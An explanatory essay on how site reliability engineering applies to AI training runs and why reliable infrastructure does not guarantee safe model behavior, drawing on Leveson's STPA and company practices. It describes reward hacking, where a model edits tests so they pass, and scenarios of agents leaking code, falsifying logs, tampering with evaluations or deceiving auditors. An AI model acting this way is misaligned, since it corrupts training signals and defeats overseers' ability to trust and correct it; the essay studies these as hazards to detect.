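# Site reliability engineering in AI training and hazards in model behavior

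## Site reliability engineering and the AI training run

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is a way of running large computer systems using measured targets, automation, on-call duty and written reviews of failures. Google developed it in the 2000s for services such as Search and Gmail, and much of the internet industry copied it. AI companies now use it on the clusters of chips that train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A cluster can hold tens of thousands of chips and train a single model for months, and parts of it fail daily.

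Google designed these practices for services that answer requests. A training run serves no users while it is under way, and it produces a model with abilities and tendencies that nobody fully specified in advance. Someone therefore has to monitor the model as well as the infrastructure that SRE was developed to manage.

### Where the discipline came from

Companies used to divide the work between developers, who wrote the software, and system administrators, who kept it running. In the *Introduction* to Google's SRE book, Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE, describes the conflict between the two groups. Developers wanted to launch features, but most outages start with a change, and administrators wanted nothing to break while they were on call. So the administrators added launch reviews with ever longer checklists, and the developers responded by calling more of their changes "flag flips"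 instead of "launches."

Sloss joined Google in 2003 to run a production team of seven. He had only ever worked as a software engineer, and he built the team he would have wanted to work in. He defines SRE as "what happens when you ask a software engineer to design an operations team." These engineers get bored doing tasks by hand and write programs to do them. To leave time for this, Google caps operational work at 50% of a team's hours. Each team is responsible for its service's availability, speed, efficiency, monitoring, emergency response and capacity, and for managing changes to the service.

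*Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) describes the whole method for outsiders and is the source of most of the standard definitions. *Reliable Machine Learning* (Chen, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) applies the method to software that learns from data. Co-author Todd Underwood later led reliability work at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adds a chapter on outages in which no single component fails.

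### Targets and error budgets

An SRE team first chooses what to measure, such as the share of requests that succeed or the time a reply takes. It then sets a service level objective (SLO), a numerical target for how well the service must work, for example 99.9% of requests answered correctly in a month. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of a search engine for Shakespeare's works that should answer in under 100 milliseconds on average.

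According to the same chapter, correctness matters for every system but is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet," because it often depends on the data in the system and not on the infrastructure. That division of labor is sensible for a search engine, but applied to a trained model, it would make someone other than the SREs responsible for most of the model's output.

An error budget is the amount of failure an SLO permits, which teams may use to make changes faster. A 99.9% target over 30 days (43,200 minutes) allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. Services spread around the world are almost never entirely down, so Google usually counts requests instead of minutes. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a 99.99% target may fail 250 of them each day.

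Sloss argues that 100% reliability is the wrong target for nearly everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. A user's laptop, home Wi-Fi and internet provider fail far more often than a service with 99.999% availability, so raising that to 100% would take enormous effort and nobody would notice the difference.

The budget also settles disputes over launches. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives the example of a service that must answer 99.999% of its queries each quarter, so a fault that loses 0.0002% of them uses a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new versions while some budget remains. Once it is gone, releases stop temporarily and effort shifts to testing and repair. This works only if the SRE team has the authority to stop a launch. The budget then serves as a release gate, which in AI development is a check that a model must pass before its training continues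 or before more people may use it.

Failures also differ in kind, which an availability percentage doesn't show. Google compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. One sometimes stops profile pictures from loading, and the other shows one user's private contacts to another. The right response to the second fault is to take the whole service down while engineers find the cause, even though this sharply lowers the availability figure.

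### On-call duty, automation and postmortems

Engineers take turns being on call, when they must start work on a problem within minutes of an alert. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical limits of five minutes for urgent systems and 30 for the rest. Two people are on duty at any time, and nobody should spend more than a quarter of their working time on call, so a team at one site needs at least eight engineers. An incident takes about six hours to handle, including the cleanup and the write-up, so nobody should face more than two in a 12-hour shift.

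According to Sloss, monitoring should never require a person to interpret raw signals. Software should send an alert if somebody must act immediately, open a ticket if the matter can wait a few days, and otherwise write a log that no one reads unless something else prompts them to. This spares people a lot of noise, but it also means that the software pages someone only for conditions that somebody anticipated.

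SREs use the word "toil" for manual, repetitive work that could be automated and that grows in step with the service. Carla Geisser, a Google SRE, considers it a bug if an operator has to touch a system during normal operation. The need for human judgment doesn't always justify manual work. According to Google's *Eliminating Toil*, a service that sends several alerts a day, each needing careful thought, is badly designed, and engineers should rebuild it until the alerts stop or the software can handle them. On a training cluster, this attitude leads to automated recovery, in which software detects a fault, removes the bad machine and restarts the run without human help.

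After a serious incident, the team writes a postmortem, an analysis of what happened, what caused it and how to prevent it from happening again. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists the usual triggers, which include lost data, long outages and any failure of the monitoring. A blameless postmortem looks for causes in the system rather than a culprit, a custom that came from healthcare and aviation. Teams avoid blame because people who expect punishment hide their mistakes. In 2014 a Google engineer told a company-wide meeting how a release he had pushed knocked out a critical service for four minutes before he rolled it back. He got a round of applause and two bonuses from his peers. Sloss adds that the most valuable postmortems cover incidents that never set off a page, since they probably point to a gap in the monitoring.

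### What happens in a training run

A training run is one continuous effort, lasting days to months, to train a model on a cluster. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts.

The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how wrong the prediction was. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that word is 0.69; at 0.9 it would be 0.11. The average loss over a large batch of text should fall as the run goes on.

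*SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), a paper on a system for locating faults in training runs, describes one training step. The chips pass the text forward through the model to get predictions, then work backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error, or loss. The result is a gradient, a list of small changes that would lower the loss. The chips pool their gradients, update the parameters and start again.

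Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise, and a grader scores the attempt. This score is the reward, and training updates the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests, all of which are imperfect. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high training score without doing what the score was meant to measure, for example by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program.

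Throughout the run, the cluster saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state from which the run can restart. *All is Not Lost* (2025) estimates that each checkpoint takes up about 700 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters. A run is healthy when its operational measures (uptime, throughput, machine health and loss) are all within target.

### Why one failure stops every chip

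Large models don't fit on one chip. In the layout Wang lists for Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters, Meta trained the model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for this work. Meta split the model's layers into 16 successive stages, with eight GPUs sharing the work of each stage, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. Meta trained 128 of these copies at once, each on different text.

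At the end of every step, all 128 copies must combine their gradients so that each starts the next step with the same parameters. Engineers call this working in lockstep. A slow GPU delays its own copy, which delays the other 127. If a GPU stops altogether, no copy can finish the step.

A lockstep job is harder to keep running than an ordinary web service because it needs every machine at once. Suppose each machine works 99% of the time and machines fail independently. If any of a website's three machines can answer a request, the site is down only when all three fail at once, which happens one millionth of the time. A lockstep job that needs all three can run about 97% of the time. With 16,384 machines, even if each one works 99.99% of the time, all of them are up at once only about 19% of the time. SREs already had a rule for this, given in the subtitle of *The Calculus of Service Availability*: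 a service can be no more available than its dependencies taken together.

Real clusters do better than 19% because they keep spare machines and swap them in, but they still lose time to every failure. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report that a Meta pretraining job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Recovery takes up to ten minutes because every GPU has to go back to the last checkpoint and reconnect to the others. That leaves as little as eight minutes of training in every 18, or 44%.

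Lockstep is a design choice, though, and engineers have begun to relax it. Salpekar and colleagues let the healthy copies of the model keep training while a broken one restarts, which raises useful training time at that scale to 80%. They measured the shorter stalls on 98,000 GPUs, but they extrapolated from 256 GPUs to conclude that the model turns out as good as before.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) goes further by splitting the cluster into groups that train separately and merge their results from time to time, without waiting for stragglers. The average time between failures for a cluster is the average time for one chip divided by the number of chips, so if each chip fails once a year, 150,000 of them produce a failure every three and a half minutes. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, 16 separate groups did useful work 86% of the time,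 compared with 40% for a single lockstep group, even when that group could drop its broken parts. The team's physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

### A service with users and a run without them

Damion Yates set up the reliability engineering team at Google DeepMind after years of more conventional work at Google. In *The One With Damion Yates and Building AI systems*, a 2026 Google podcast episode, he says he expects training in which machines work in lockstep to horrify site reliability engineers who are new to it. They are used to adding machines for safety, but with a training run, he says, "it's worse when you make it bigger."

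He also had to rethink how much an outage matters. When he arrived, the laboratory had no public users. Its head, Demis Hassabis, had told the staff that human-level AI was ten years away, so the joke was that an hour of downtime made it "10 years plus an hour." Now a stalled run idles so many chips that Google's Yates compares it to an outage of one of the company's public services. Other jobs can't use the idle chips, because making room for them takes longer than restarting the run.

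The lack of users also makes faults in a training run harder to detect. When a map service stops finding places, people notice within minutes and complain. A training run has no customers to do that, and the finished model exists only at the end. Developers can test checkpoints along the way, but they learn only about the things they decide to test.

Sloss attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system, so SREs introduce changes gradually and reverse the ones that cause trouble. A training run, by contrast, is meant to change the model at every step for weeks. An engineer can return to an earlier checkpoint, but only after someone notices that a change was bad.

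### Capability, disposition and model quality

People who discuss whether a model turned out well may mean any of three properties, all of which a locksmith can illustrate. A capability is something a model can do, just as a locksmith can open your front door whether or not anyone asks.

A disposition is what a model tends to do across situations, including untested ones. A locksmith who leaves the neighbors' doors alone even when they are all away on holiday has a good disposition. Disposition is the hardest of the three to check because a test covers only the situations somebody thought to include.

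Model quality is how well a model does the tasks it was built for, as measured by standardized tests called evaluations. A model can score well on these tests and still behave harmfully, just as a locksmith who opens customers' locks without damage can also be a burglar.

A behavioral hazard is a capability or disposition that a model acquires in training and that could lead to harm. Examples include skill at breaking into computer networks and a tendency to hide mistakes from the people checking the work.

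## Reliability and safety as different properties

The charge against SRE in AI training is that engineers can run a cluster superbly and never notice that the model on it is turning out badly. As an argument, it has four premises:

1. Reliability teams answer for the run and not for the model.
2. Their instruments cannot show a change in the model's disposition.
3. Their standard responses to trouble favor keeping the run going.
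4. No other team with equal authority watches the model's behavior during training.

The conclusion is that a behavioral hazard can grow unseen in a well-run training run.

The evidence on each premise may differ from company to company. The conclusion depends most on the last premise. If a safety team reads samples of the model's output every day and can halt the run, it hardly matters that the engineers who maintain the chips never see those samples.

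The argument also assumes that a system can work exactly as specified and still be dangerous. That idea comes from safety engineering and is much older than large language models.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor, had worked on the safety of software-controlled systems for about thirty years when she published *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She begins by rejecting the assumption that a system is safe as long as nothing in it fails, which she considers one of the most widespread in engineering.

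Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as the loss of life, property or a scientific mission. Engineers therefore measure reliability against a specification, but an accident can involve a loss that no specification mentions.

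Her first example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines on touchdown, which it detected from signals sent by the landing legs. The legs normally also sent spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these as touchdown, as its specification required, and cut the engines while the lander was still in the air, causing it to crash. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have saved the lander, because both met their specifications and the mistake was in how the designers had combined them.

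A system can fail often and still be safe if its designers make it fail harmlessly. An elevator that stops at the slightest fault is unreliable, but its passengers don't fall down the shaft. Similarly, operators who ignore a procedure sometimes prevent an accident that the procedure would have caused. Leveson says that the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, happened because the operators followed the instructions from their training.

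A whole system can be reliable and still unsafe, so the distinction does not apply only to components like the lander's. Leveson's example is a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while leaking toxins into the neighborhood. The plant's goal is to make chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbors is a constraint on how it may do so. An engineer could write that constraint into the specification, and the leaking plant would then count as unreliable, but this works only for harms that somebody thought to write down. Leveson points out that where there are no requirements, nothing counts as a failure. Developers of language models set precise targets for uptime, throughput and loss, but describe the behavior they want much more loosely.

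### The same accident in a training run

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train a model on programming exercises. The grader runs tests on each attempt and scores it 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The model can edit any file in its workspace, including the tests, because some exercises require it to write its own.

The model solves 40% of the exercises honestly, so an honest attempt earns 0.4 points on average. It sometimes changes a failing test so that the test passes, which earns 1 point every time. Even if this reward hacking occurs in only one attempt in a thousand at first, it will tend to spread, and fastest on the hardest exercises, where honest attempts earn least.

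No component has failed in this run. The grader reported the test results correctly, the workspace gave the model the intended access, and the training software favored the attempts with the highest scores. Every machine is up, and the average score is climbing. As with the lander, the problem is that a signal has two possible causes and the designers planned for only one. A test can pass because the program works or because the model has tampered with the test.

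Another run might crash every few hours and waste a third of its chips' time, yet never teach the model this habit because its designers kept the test files out of the model's reach. That run would be less reliable but safer in this respect.

### Choosing the system boundary

A hazard, in Leveson's sense, is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. She excludes any state the system has to be in to do its job. In air traffic control, the hazard is two planes flying closer together than the minimum separation, not simply two planes in the air. By the same rule, programming skill can't be a hazard in a model built to write programs, but having that skill behind safeguards meant for a weaker model can be.

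The hazards an analyst finds depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. If the system is only a chemical plant, the hazard is an uncontrolled release, and the wind and the people living nearby are part of the environment. If the system also includes the local government, building homes next to the plant becomes a hazard too, and zoning laws and evacuation plans become ways to control it. Leveson considers the choice of boundary arbitrary in principle, but in practice she advises including whatever the designers can control, because it makes little sense to hold them responsible for things they can't, such as the wind.

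For a training run, the narrowest sensible boundary is the cluster. Within it, the model is a file that the engineers must not lose, and the hazards include corrupted checkpoints and network faults that spread between racks. An analysis with this boundary treats a checkpoint of a model that tampers with tests like any other checkpoint. A wider boundary includes the training data, the grader and the evaluations, which lets an analyst find the hazard in the programming example, where the model can raise its score without doing the task. If the boundary includes the whole company, the hazards also include staff using a checkpoint that nobody has tested for unwanted behavior.

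SREs can reasonably draw the boundary at the cluster, since Leveson holds that the designers of a component are responsible only for hazards they can control. She also says that somebody should first analyze the larger system and assign each group its share of the safety requirements. If nobody does that at an AI company, every team can do its own job properly while no one is responsible for the hazard in the grader.

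### The reply from inside SRE

Some senior SREs already accept most of this. In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) announce that Google's SRE organization has adopted Leveson's methods. Treynor Sloss founded the discipline, and Falzone leads SRE teams that work on Google Maps. They write that error budgets suited simple web services, but Google's products now face losses that must never occur, such as privacy breaches. They also say that SREs spent fifteen years mostly making sure that systems behaved as designed, and now also have to ask whether the design is right.

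They adopted STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory that treats an accident as a failure of control. "Control" has its engineering meaning here, as when a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four things every controller needs, a list that goes back to the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby: a goal (20 degrees), a way to act (a switch on the heater), a model of the system (the heater warms the room) and a way to observe it (a thermometer). STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method of searching for hazards in advance by asking how each controller in a system could go wrong.

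Their main example is a Google program called the quota rightsizer, which tracks how much computing capacity each internal service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 it received usage figures for a critical service that were far too low, and it calculated a new quota from them, exactly as designed. Google's system delayed such cuts for several weeks so that someone could object, but it never notified anyone that a cut was pending. The cut took effect, and a major outage followed.

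The service was up and healthy by the usual measures for all that time. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that the system was in a hazard state, and that engineers looking for one would have had weeks to act. Across their analyses, they also noticed that engineers tend to have a better understanding of how a controller acts than of how it gets its information. The rightsizer's engineers had put great care into the algorithm that adjusted quotas and much less into the usage figures it depended on.

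Google's use of STPA suggests that SREs can do more than count failures, but most of the evidence that the method works comes from Google itself. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report finding hundreds of dangerous scenarios, with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes an earlier pilot in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgment was made in hindsight, and neither account compares STPA with another method given the same amount of time. Google has continued this work, and its page on STPA lists two talks from SRE conferences in 2025 and an analysis of a Google Maps incident that used CAST, the version of the method for accidents that have already happened.

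All these cases concern live services and their infrastructure. STPA can be applied more widely, but the analyst first chooses which losses to prevent. If the list includes only outages and wasted chips, even a thorough analysis can miss hazards in model behavior.

### An STPA of a training run

Nobody seems to have published an STPA of a frontier training run. Applied to the programming example, it would go roughly as follows.

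The analyst first lists the losses, which might include harm to the public from the finished model, loss of control over the company's own code, and months of wasted computing. The analyst then lists the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as "the model can raise its score by tampering with the grader" and "the model has a harmful disposition that nobody at the company knows about." Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the model must not be able to tamper with the grader." A second constraint requires the company to detect and respond to any tampering that happens anyway.

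In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. Company leaders set goals and deadlines for the research team. The research team chooses the data and the grader, and it can pause the run or go back to an earlier checkpoint. SREs and their recovery software can stop and restart the job. Information flows in the other direction. SREs receive machine health and loss, researchers receive scores and evaluation results, and leaders receive summaries. The analyst then checks each controller against Ashby's four conditions. For example, SREs who receive only machine health and loss can stop the job but can't tell that the model has started to cheat.

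In the third step, the analyst asks how each action in the diagram could be unsafe. Falzone and Treynor Sloss give four possibilities, applied here to two of the actions.

| How the action is unsafe | Pausing the run | Going back to a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Evaluations show that the model edits tests, and training continues | The team fixes the grader but continues from a model that already has the habit |
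| It is wrong or inadequate | The team pauses training, but staff go on using the latest checkpoint | The team picks a checkpoint from after the habit formed |
| The timing or order is wrong | The team pauses only after giving the model access to the company's code | The team restarts before it has fixed the grader |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Training resumes before anyone knows why the model cheats | Does not apply, since this action has no duration |

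The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. For example, if the model is cheating and the run doesn't pause, the research lead may know about the cheating but continue because of a deadline. The lead may also not know, because the evaluations never include an exercise in which the model can reach the test files. Or an engineer may stop the job, but the recovery software treats the stop as a crash and restarts it. The job may also stop as ordered while another job continues training a copy of the same checkpoint.

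Each scenario leads to a requirement. In the scenario about recovery software, the software must distinguish a deliberate pause from a crash, and must not undo a pause that somebody ordered because of the model's behavior. An SRE is more likely to think of that requirement than a safety researcher is, which is a reason to include both in the analysis. The analyst then changes the design and repeats the steps, because a new control can fail in new ways. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a paper on STPA for products that contain machine learning, describes the same loop.

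### STPA papers on frontier AI

Researchers began to apply STPA to frontier AI in 2025, mostly to finished models already in use. Mylius analyzes an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak its code. In one scenario, the safeguards team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown, because the company wants the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) observe that an AI system might operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. They consider only systems in operation, and leave out the problem of giving a model the right aims and the case of an AI that modifies its own training.

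Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, treat a whole AI company as the system, which they reconstruct from public documents. They again study the use of a model, here a coding agent for the company's own engineers. They found that published safety frameworks mention an authority to pause or restrict a model but don't specify who holds it. They acknowledge that such a person may well exist, but outsiders can't check. They also describe how protection can lapse even when every part is working. For instance, when a company upgrades its agent overnight, the monitoring still has the settings that suited the old model.

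Two other papers deal more directly with training, though neither covers a large language model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) treats the team that develops a medical prediction model as the controller. It lists twelve unsafe actions, including optimizing for the wrong thing and letting the answers leak into the training data. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) examines a delivery drone that learns to fly through a forest by reinforcement learning. Ordinary flight software has separate modules for perception, planning and steering that an analyst can examine individually. The drone has a single neural network, so the paper instead divides the flight into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. It proposes testing each phase with faulty sensors and strong wind, then using the hazards found to adjust training, for example by adding a penalty for hard landings.

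The drone's designers could do this because they knew what a flight consists of and what counts as a crash. A general-purpose language model has no standard task to divide up. Unlike a drone or a quota rightsizer, it may also be able to interfere with the people and software controlling it. *Engineering a safer world*, a 2026 essay named after Leveson's book and written by a former risk modeler at the UK's AI Security Institute, treats this as the main difference between AI and the systems Leveson wrote about. A capable agent could falsify logs, tamper with evaluations or deceive its overseers, so the analyst has to consider security as well as accidents. STPA can cover such cases if the analyst thinks to include them. In one of Mylius's scenarios, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise find highly suspicious.

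## Where reliability teams at AI companies draw the limits of their job

The first premise of the charge is that reliability teams are responsible for the training run but not for the model it produces. AI companies don't publish charts showing who is responsible for what, so the evidence comes from reliability engineers' interviews and talks, news reports and job postings. Most of it concerns Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have divided the work differently.

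### A small team at Google DeepMind

When Damion Yates moved to DeepMind about ten years ago, it had at most 200 staff and wanted him to raise its computing quotas whenever researchers ran out. He did this for about six months, decided it was unsustainable, and set up a reliability team. He built monitoring for the GPUs, which Google's dashboards didn't yet cover. He also taught new researchers to save checkpoints and retry a failed request instead of letting the whole experiment crash.

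DeepMind now has about 6,000 people, but Yates's team, which he puts at about five, has barely grown, so it has to choose its work carefully. In his Google interview, Yates says the team chooses projects mainly by whether leadership calls them important, because it doesn't always know what the latest big thing is. It also helps groups that have already tried to make their systems reliable before those that have built only features and want someone else to do the rest. Gemini, Google's main family of models, is a top priority. Yates's engineers support its training but have no part in serving it.

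Yates wants to protect researchers' time as well as machines. Some years ago he learned that research scientists were DeepMind's most expensive resource, so his team started handling some of the faults that stopped them from building their code. By that standard, the team does well when researchers lose little time, and a training run that finished on schedule but produced a deceitful model would not count against it.

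Model behavior never comes up in the interview, but the hosts wanted to know how to bring SRE to a research laboratory and didn't ask about it. The omission is therefore very weak evidence that the laboratory ignores model behavior.

In Google Prodcast's *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, two members of Google's Gemini safety team describe their work on model behavior. Before a launch, they use automated red teaming, in which software tries many ways of provoking a model into bad behavior. After the launch, they watch for new problems and correct the model, which can take hours or weeks depending on the method. They talk almost entirely about models that are about to launch or already in use, so it is unclear from the interview whether anyone on the team reads the output of a training run in progress or could stop one.

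### The team OpenAI closed

OpenAI hired Todd Underwood in late 2023 to build an SRE team for research and training, separate from its existing SRE team for products. The data center news site DCD reported that the head of OpenAI's research platform disbanded the new team in September 2024, only a month after it had been advertising jobs. Underwood lost his job, and his engineers moved to other research teams, including those for supercomputing, hardware health and post-training (the stages of training that follow pretraining). The product SRE team continued as before.

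Underwood wrote publicly that he had "not been successful" and that building a new function remotely at a frenetic research startup was not one of his strengths. He didn't elaborate, and OpenAI didn't comment. The company may have cared less about reliable training than about reliable products, or it may have decided that reliability engineers work better inside the teams they support. Nothing in the report indicates that Underwood's team had been monitoring model behavior, so closing it probably didn't remove a check on the models.

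OpenAI's job postings from mid-2026 fit the second explanation somewhat better, because several of its research teams now recruit people to keep training reliable. Two of the jobs fit the premise exactly. The *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure* keeps supercomputers stable during training and cuts restart times from hours to minutes. The *Software Engineer, Hardware Health* joins a team that maximizes "healthy, usable compute," where "healthy" describes chips and networks. That team protects OpenAI's production and research workloads from broken hardware, and OpenAI calls it their last line of defense.

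OpenAI's *Software Engineer, RL Training Infra* describes a job in the group that runs reinforcement learning for the models OpenAI releases. The group decides which changes go into the final run and then spends its time "babysitting" that run. The engineer's main task is to keep runs "fast, reliable, and unblocked," but the duties include debugging failures that cut across model behavior, training data and evaluation systems. The engineer therefore can't treat the model's behavior as another team's responsibility. However, OpenAI doesn't say what counts as a failure. An agent that keeps calling the wrong tool obviously does, but one that earns high scores by cheating may look like a success.

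### Two kinds of reliability work at Anthropic

Underwood joined Anthropic in November 2024 as head of reliability and built a team called AI Reliability Engineering (AIRE). When he announced the move, he invited people to tell him about problems with Claude's "availability, quality, latency" (as DCD reported), and it was characteristic of him to include quality.

The job descriptions for Anthropic's AIRE team are about serving models. According to *Staff + Senior Software Engineer, AI Reliability*, a posting from early 2026, the team looks after every step between a customer's software and Anthropic's chips, sets service-level objectives (SLOs) for serving, and leads incident response. AIRE engineer Alex Palcuie describes his job as "keeping Claude up."

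A different team handles reliability in pretraining. Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, online in January 2026, describes engineers who train its production models and keep the runs going. They are on call during launches and investigate everything from hardware errors to training dynamics (how the model's learning progresses). The ideal candidate wants to split their time about equally between research and engineering. The stated aims include shorter training steps, more uptime and better model performance, and the duties don't mention the model's disposition.

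On Anthropic's pretraining team, the same people look after the machines and make the model, so they are better placed to notice something odd about the model than an engineer who sees only machine health. But they will still miss a bad disposition in the model if they measure only speed, uptime and performance.

### Underwood's case for owning model quality

Underwood has argued for years that SREs draw the limits of their job too narrowly. In the abstract of his talk *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021), he recalls "fuzzy demarcation" at Google between his engineers and the teams that built models. When a model did badly, it was hard to tell whether the infrastructure, the model or the data was the cause. According to the abstract of TWIML's *Model Quality as a Reliability Problem*, a 2022 talk by Google's senior director of machine-learning SRE, production engineers generally avoid measuring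 model quality, although it is the only test that covers the whole system, from stored data to the final answer.

In *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*, a 2025 interview on Google Prodcast, Underwood gives his fullest argument that model quality, measured end to end, is the only SLO that people working on machine learning reliability can have. He gives the example of a payment fraud system whose servers are running and whose model is up to date, but which flags every transaction as fraudulent. The business cannot accept any payments, so the system might as well be down. Similarly, if Amazon's recommendation system offered every customer a robot for cleaning cat litter, Amazon would lose a lot of money even though all its machines were working perfectly.

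SREs tend to say that model quality is not their problem, and Underwood thinks this is a mistake. A company runs a model only because it does something useful, so once it stops doing that, there is no service left to keep reliable. He admits this puts SREs in an awkward position, since the person running a model usually didn't make it.

If more SREs accepted this argument, the premise would be false for model quality but still partly true for disposition. The fraud detector and the recommendation system both fail at the task their owners built them for, and the owners would soon see the effect in their sales. A model with a behavioral hazard can still do its task well. The model that tampers with tests may write excellent programs when it can't reach the test files, so it could meet a quality target throughout.

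Underwood comes closer to behavioral hazards when he talks about safety checks on a model in use. Anthropic runs live checks on conversations to stop people from getting help with, for example, biological weapons. If those checks malfunction, they can shut down every user's session, so they are a reliability problem as well as a safety problem. AIRE supports the systems that run these checks, and by August 2026 Anthropic was also recruiting an SRE specifically for them (*Staff+ Site Reliability Engineer, Safeguards ML Infra*). Some SREs therefore work directly on AI safety, but these jobs cover models in service and don't involve watching what a model is learning during training.

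Underwood's own work on training has concentrated on infrastructure. In *Do Re MI for Training Metrics* (Underwood, 2024), a talk he gave while at OpenAI, he again calls quality a reliability problem but says the talk is about "systems engineering, not machine learning, not model quality."

### Whose fault is a bad model?

Underwood has a simple rule for who should investigate. If a colleague launches a new model that nobody has used before and it is terrible, the colleague should take it back and fix it. But if a model has worked well for several weeks, nobody has touched it, and it and five others suddenly produce garbage, the systems they share are probably at fault, so the problem belongs to the SREs.

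The rule works because unrelated models rarely fail together. If each of the six has a 1% chance of going bad by itself in a given week, the chance that all six go bad that week is one in a trillion. A single fault in the shared infrastructure is far more likely.

The rule is less useful for a model that is still in training. It compares a model's present behavior with its behavior during a period when it worked and nobody changed it, but training changes the model at every step. A company may also have only one frontier run under way, with no other models to compare it to.

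Models in training can also share things other than machines, such as a grader. If a company trains six models with the same flawed grader, all six may learn to cheat. Underwood's rule would correctly point to a shared cause, but the SREs would find nothing wrong with the chips, the network or the storage. The rule also applies only after somebody has noticed that a model is bad. If all six models cheat successfully, their scores will rise, and people may not notice the problem.

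### The defense from division of labor

The Google Prodcast hosts asked Underwood whether SREs could still stand up for users and tell a product team that its plan is a bad idea. He traced that role back to the early system administrators, who could read everyone's private data and took the responsibility seriously. He said AI is different because the worrying capabilities are much more subtle than a leaked credit card number. A company might launch a model that is dangerous only for a few people in very odd circumstances.

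Underwood thinks finding such dangers takes skilled researchers, a trust and safety team, red teams (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) and a company organized around prevention. His example is a colleague with a PhD who used one of Anthropic's models to break into a computer network from start to finish, worked out how it had succeeded, and found that other companies' models could do it too. That took four weeks, which Underwood considers quick. He says an SRE won't do this kind of work in a morning before an on-call shift.

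This is a good argument for keeping the job narrow. SREs have limited time and are experts in other things. If Yates's five engineers also had to judge whether Gemini was becoming deceptive, they would probably do it badly and have less time for the cluster. Underwood doesn't mention another reason for separation. People whose success depends on uptime have a motive to explain away signs that a run should stop, so someone else should judge those signs.

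On this view, even if reliability teams don't check models for hazardous behavior, they aren't at fault as long as someone else is responsible for checking.

An SRE can leave a problem to another team only if that team exists, and companies reorganize often. In May 2024, four months before it closed Underwood's team, OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised that team 20% of its computing power, but according to DCD, several former employees told reporters that the team never received it. OpenAI had other safety staff, but the example shows that an SRE who leaves a problem to another team also depends on that team's budget.

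### Hazards that every team leaves to another

The defense is weakest when a hazard doesn't clearly belong to any team. Tiengo Ferreira, the technical lead in the Google Prodcast interview about Gemini's safety, used to work on Google Search, where he found it easy to distinguish safety issues from quality issues. With language models, he finds the boundary "squishy." He asks whether a sycophantic model, one that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily, is a safety issue or a quality issue. If the safety and quality teams each consider the problem the other's responsibility, the model can remain sycophantic even though both teams are doing their jobs conscientiously.

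Unclear boundaries can also leave one team with too much work. Yates's engineers still receive security bug reports, although DeepMind now has a security team of at least 50. When he raised this, the security team agreed that the work sounded like theirs but said they were busy and his people seemed to be coping. His engineers were at least receiving and handling those reports, whereas a training run has no users to report a behavioral hazard.

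Third, the first team to see the evidence may explain it in its own terms. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) describes a rise in server errors on New Year's Eve. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, and it traced the errors to a bug that made the image-processing code fail on requests with exactly 22 images. That would have been enough for him to report the bug to the team responsible for the API, the interface that customers' software uses.

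Claude then looked at who was sending the requests. About 200 accounts had all started sending exactly 22 images that night. They belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 accounts, most of them never used, that had been created at nine a minute with the same pattern of email address. Claude concluded this was fraud. Palcuie says that without Claude he would have treated the errors as a bug and not paged the account-abuse team.

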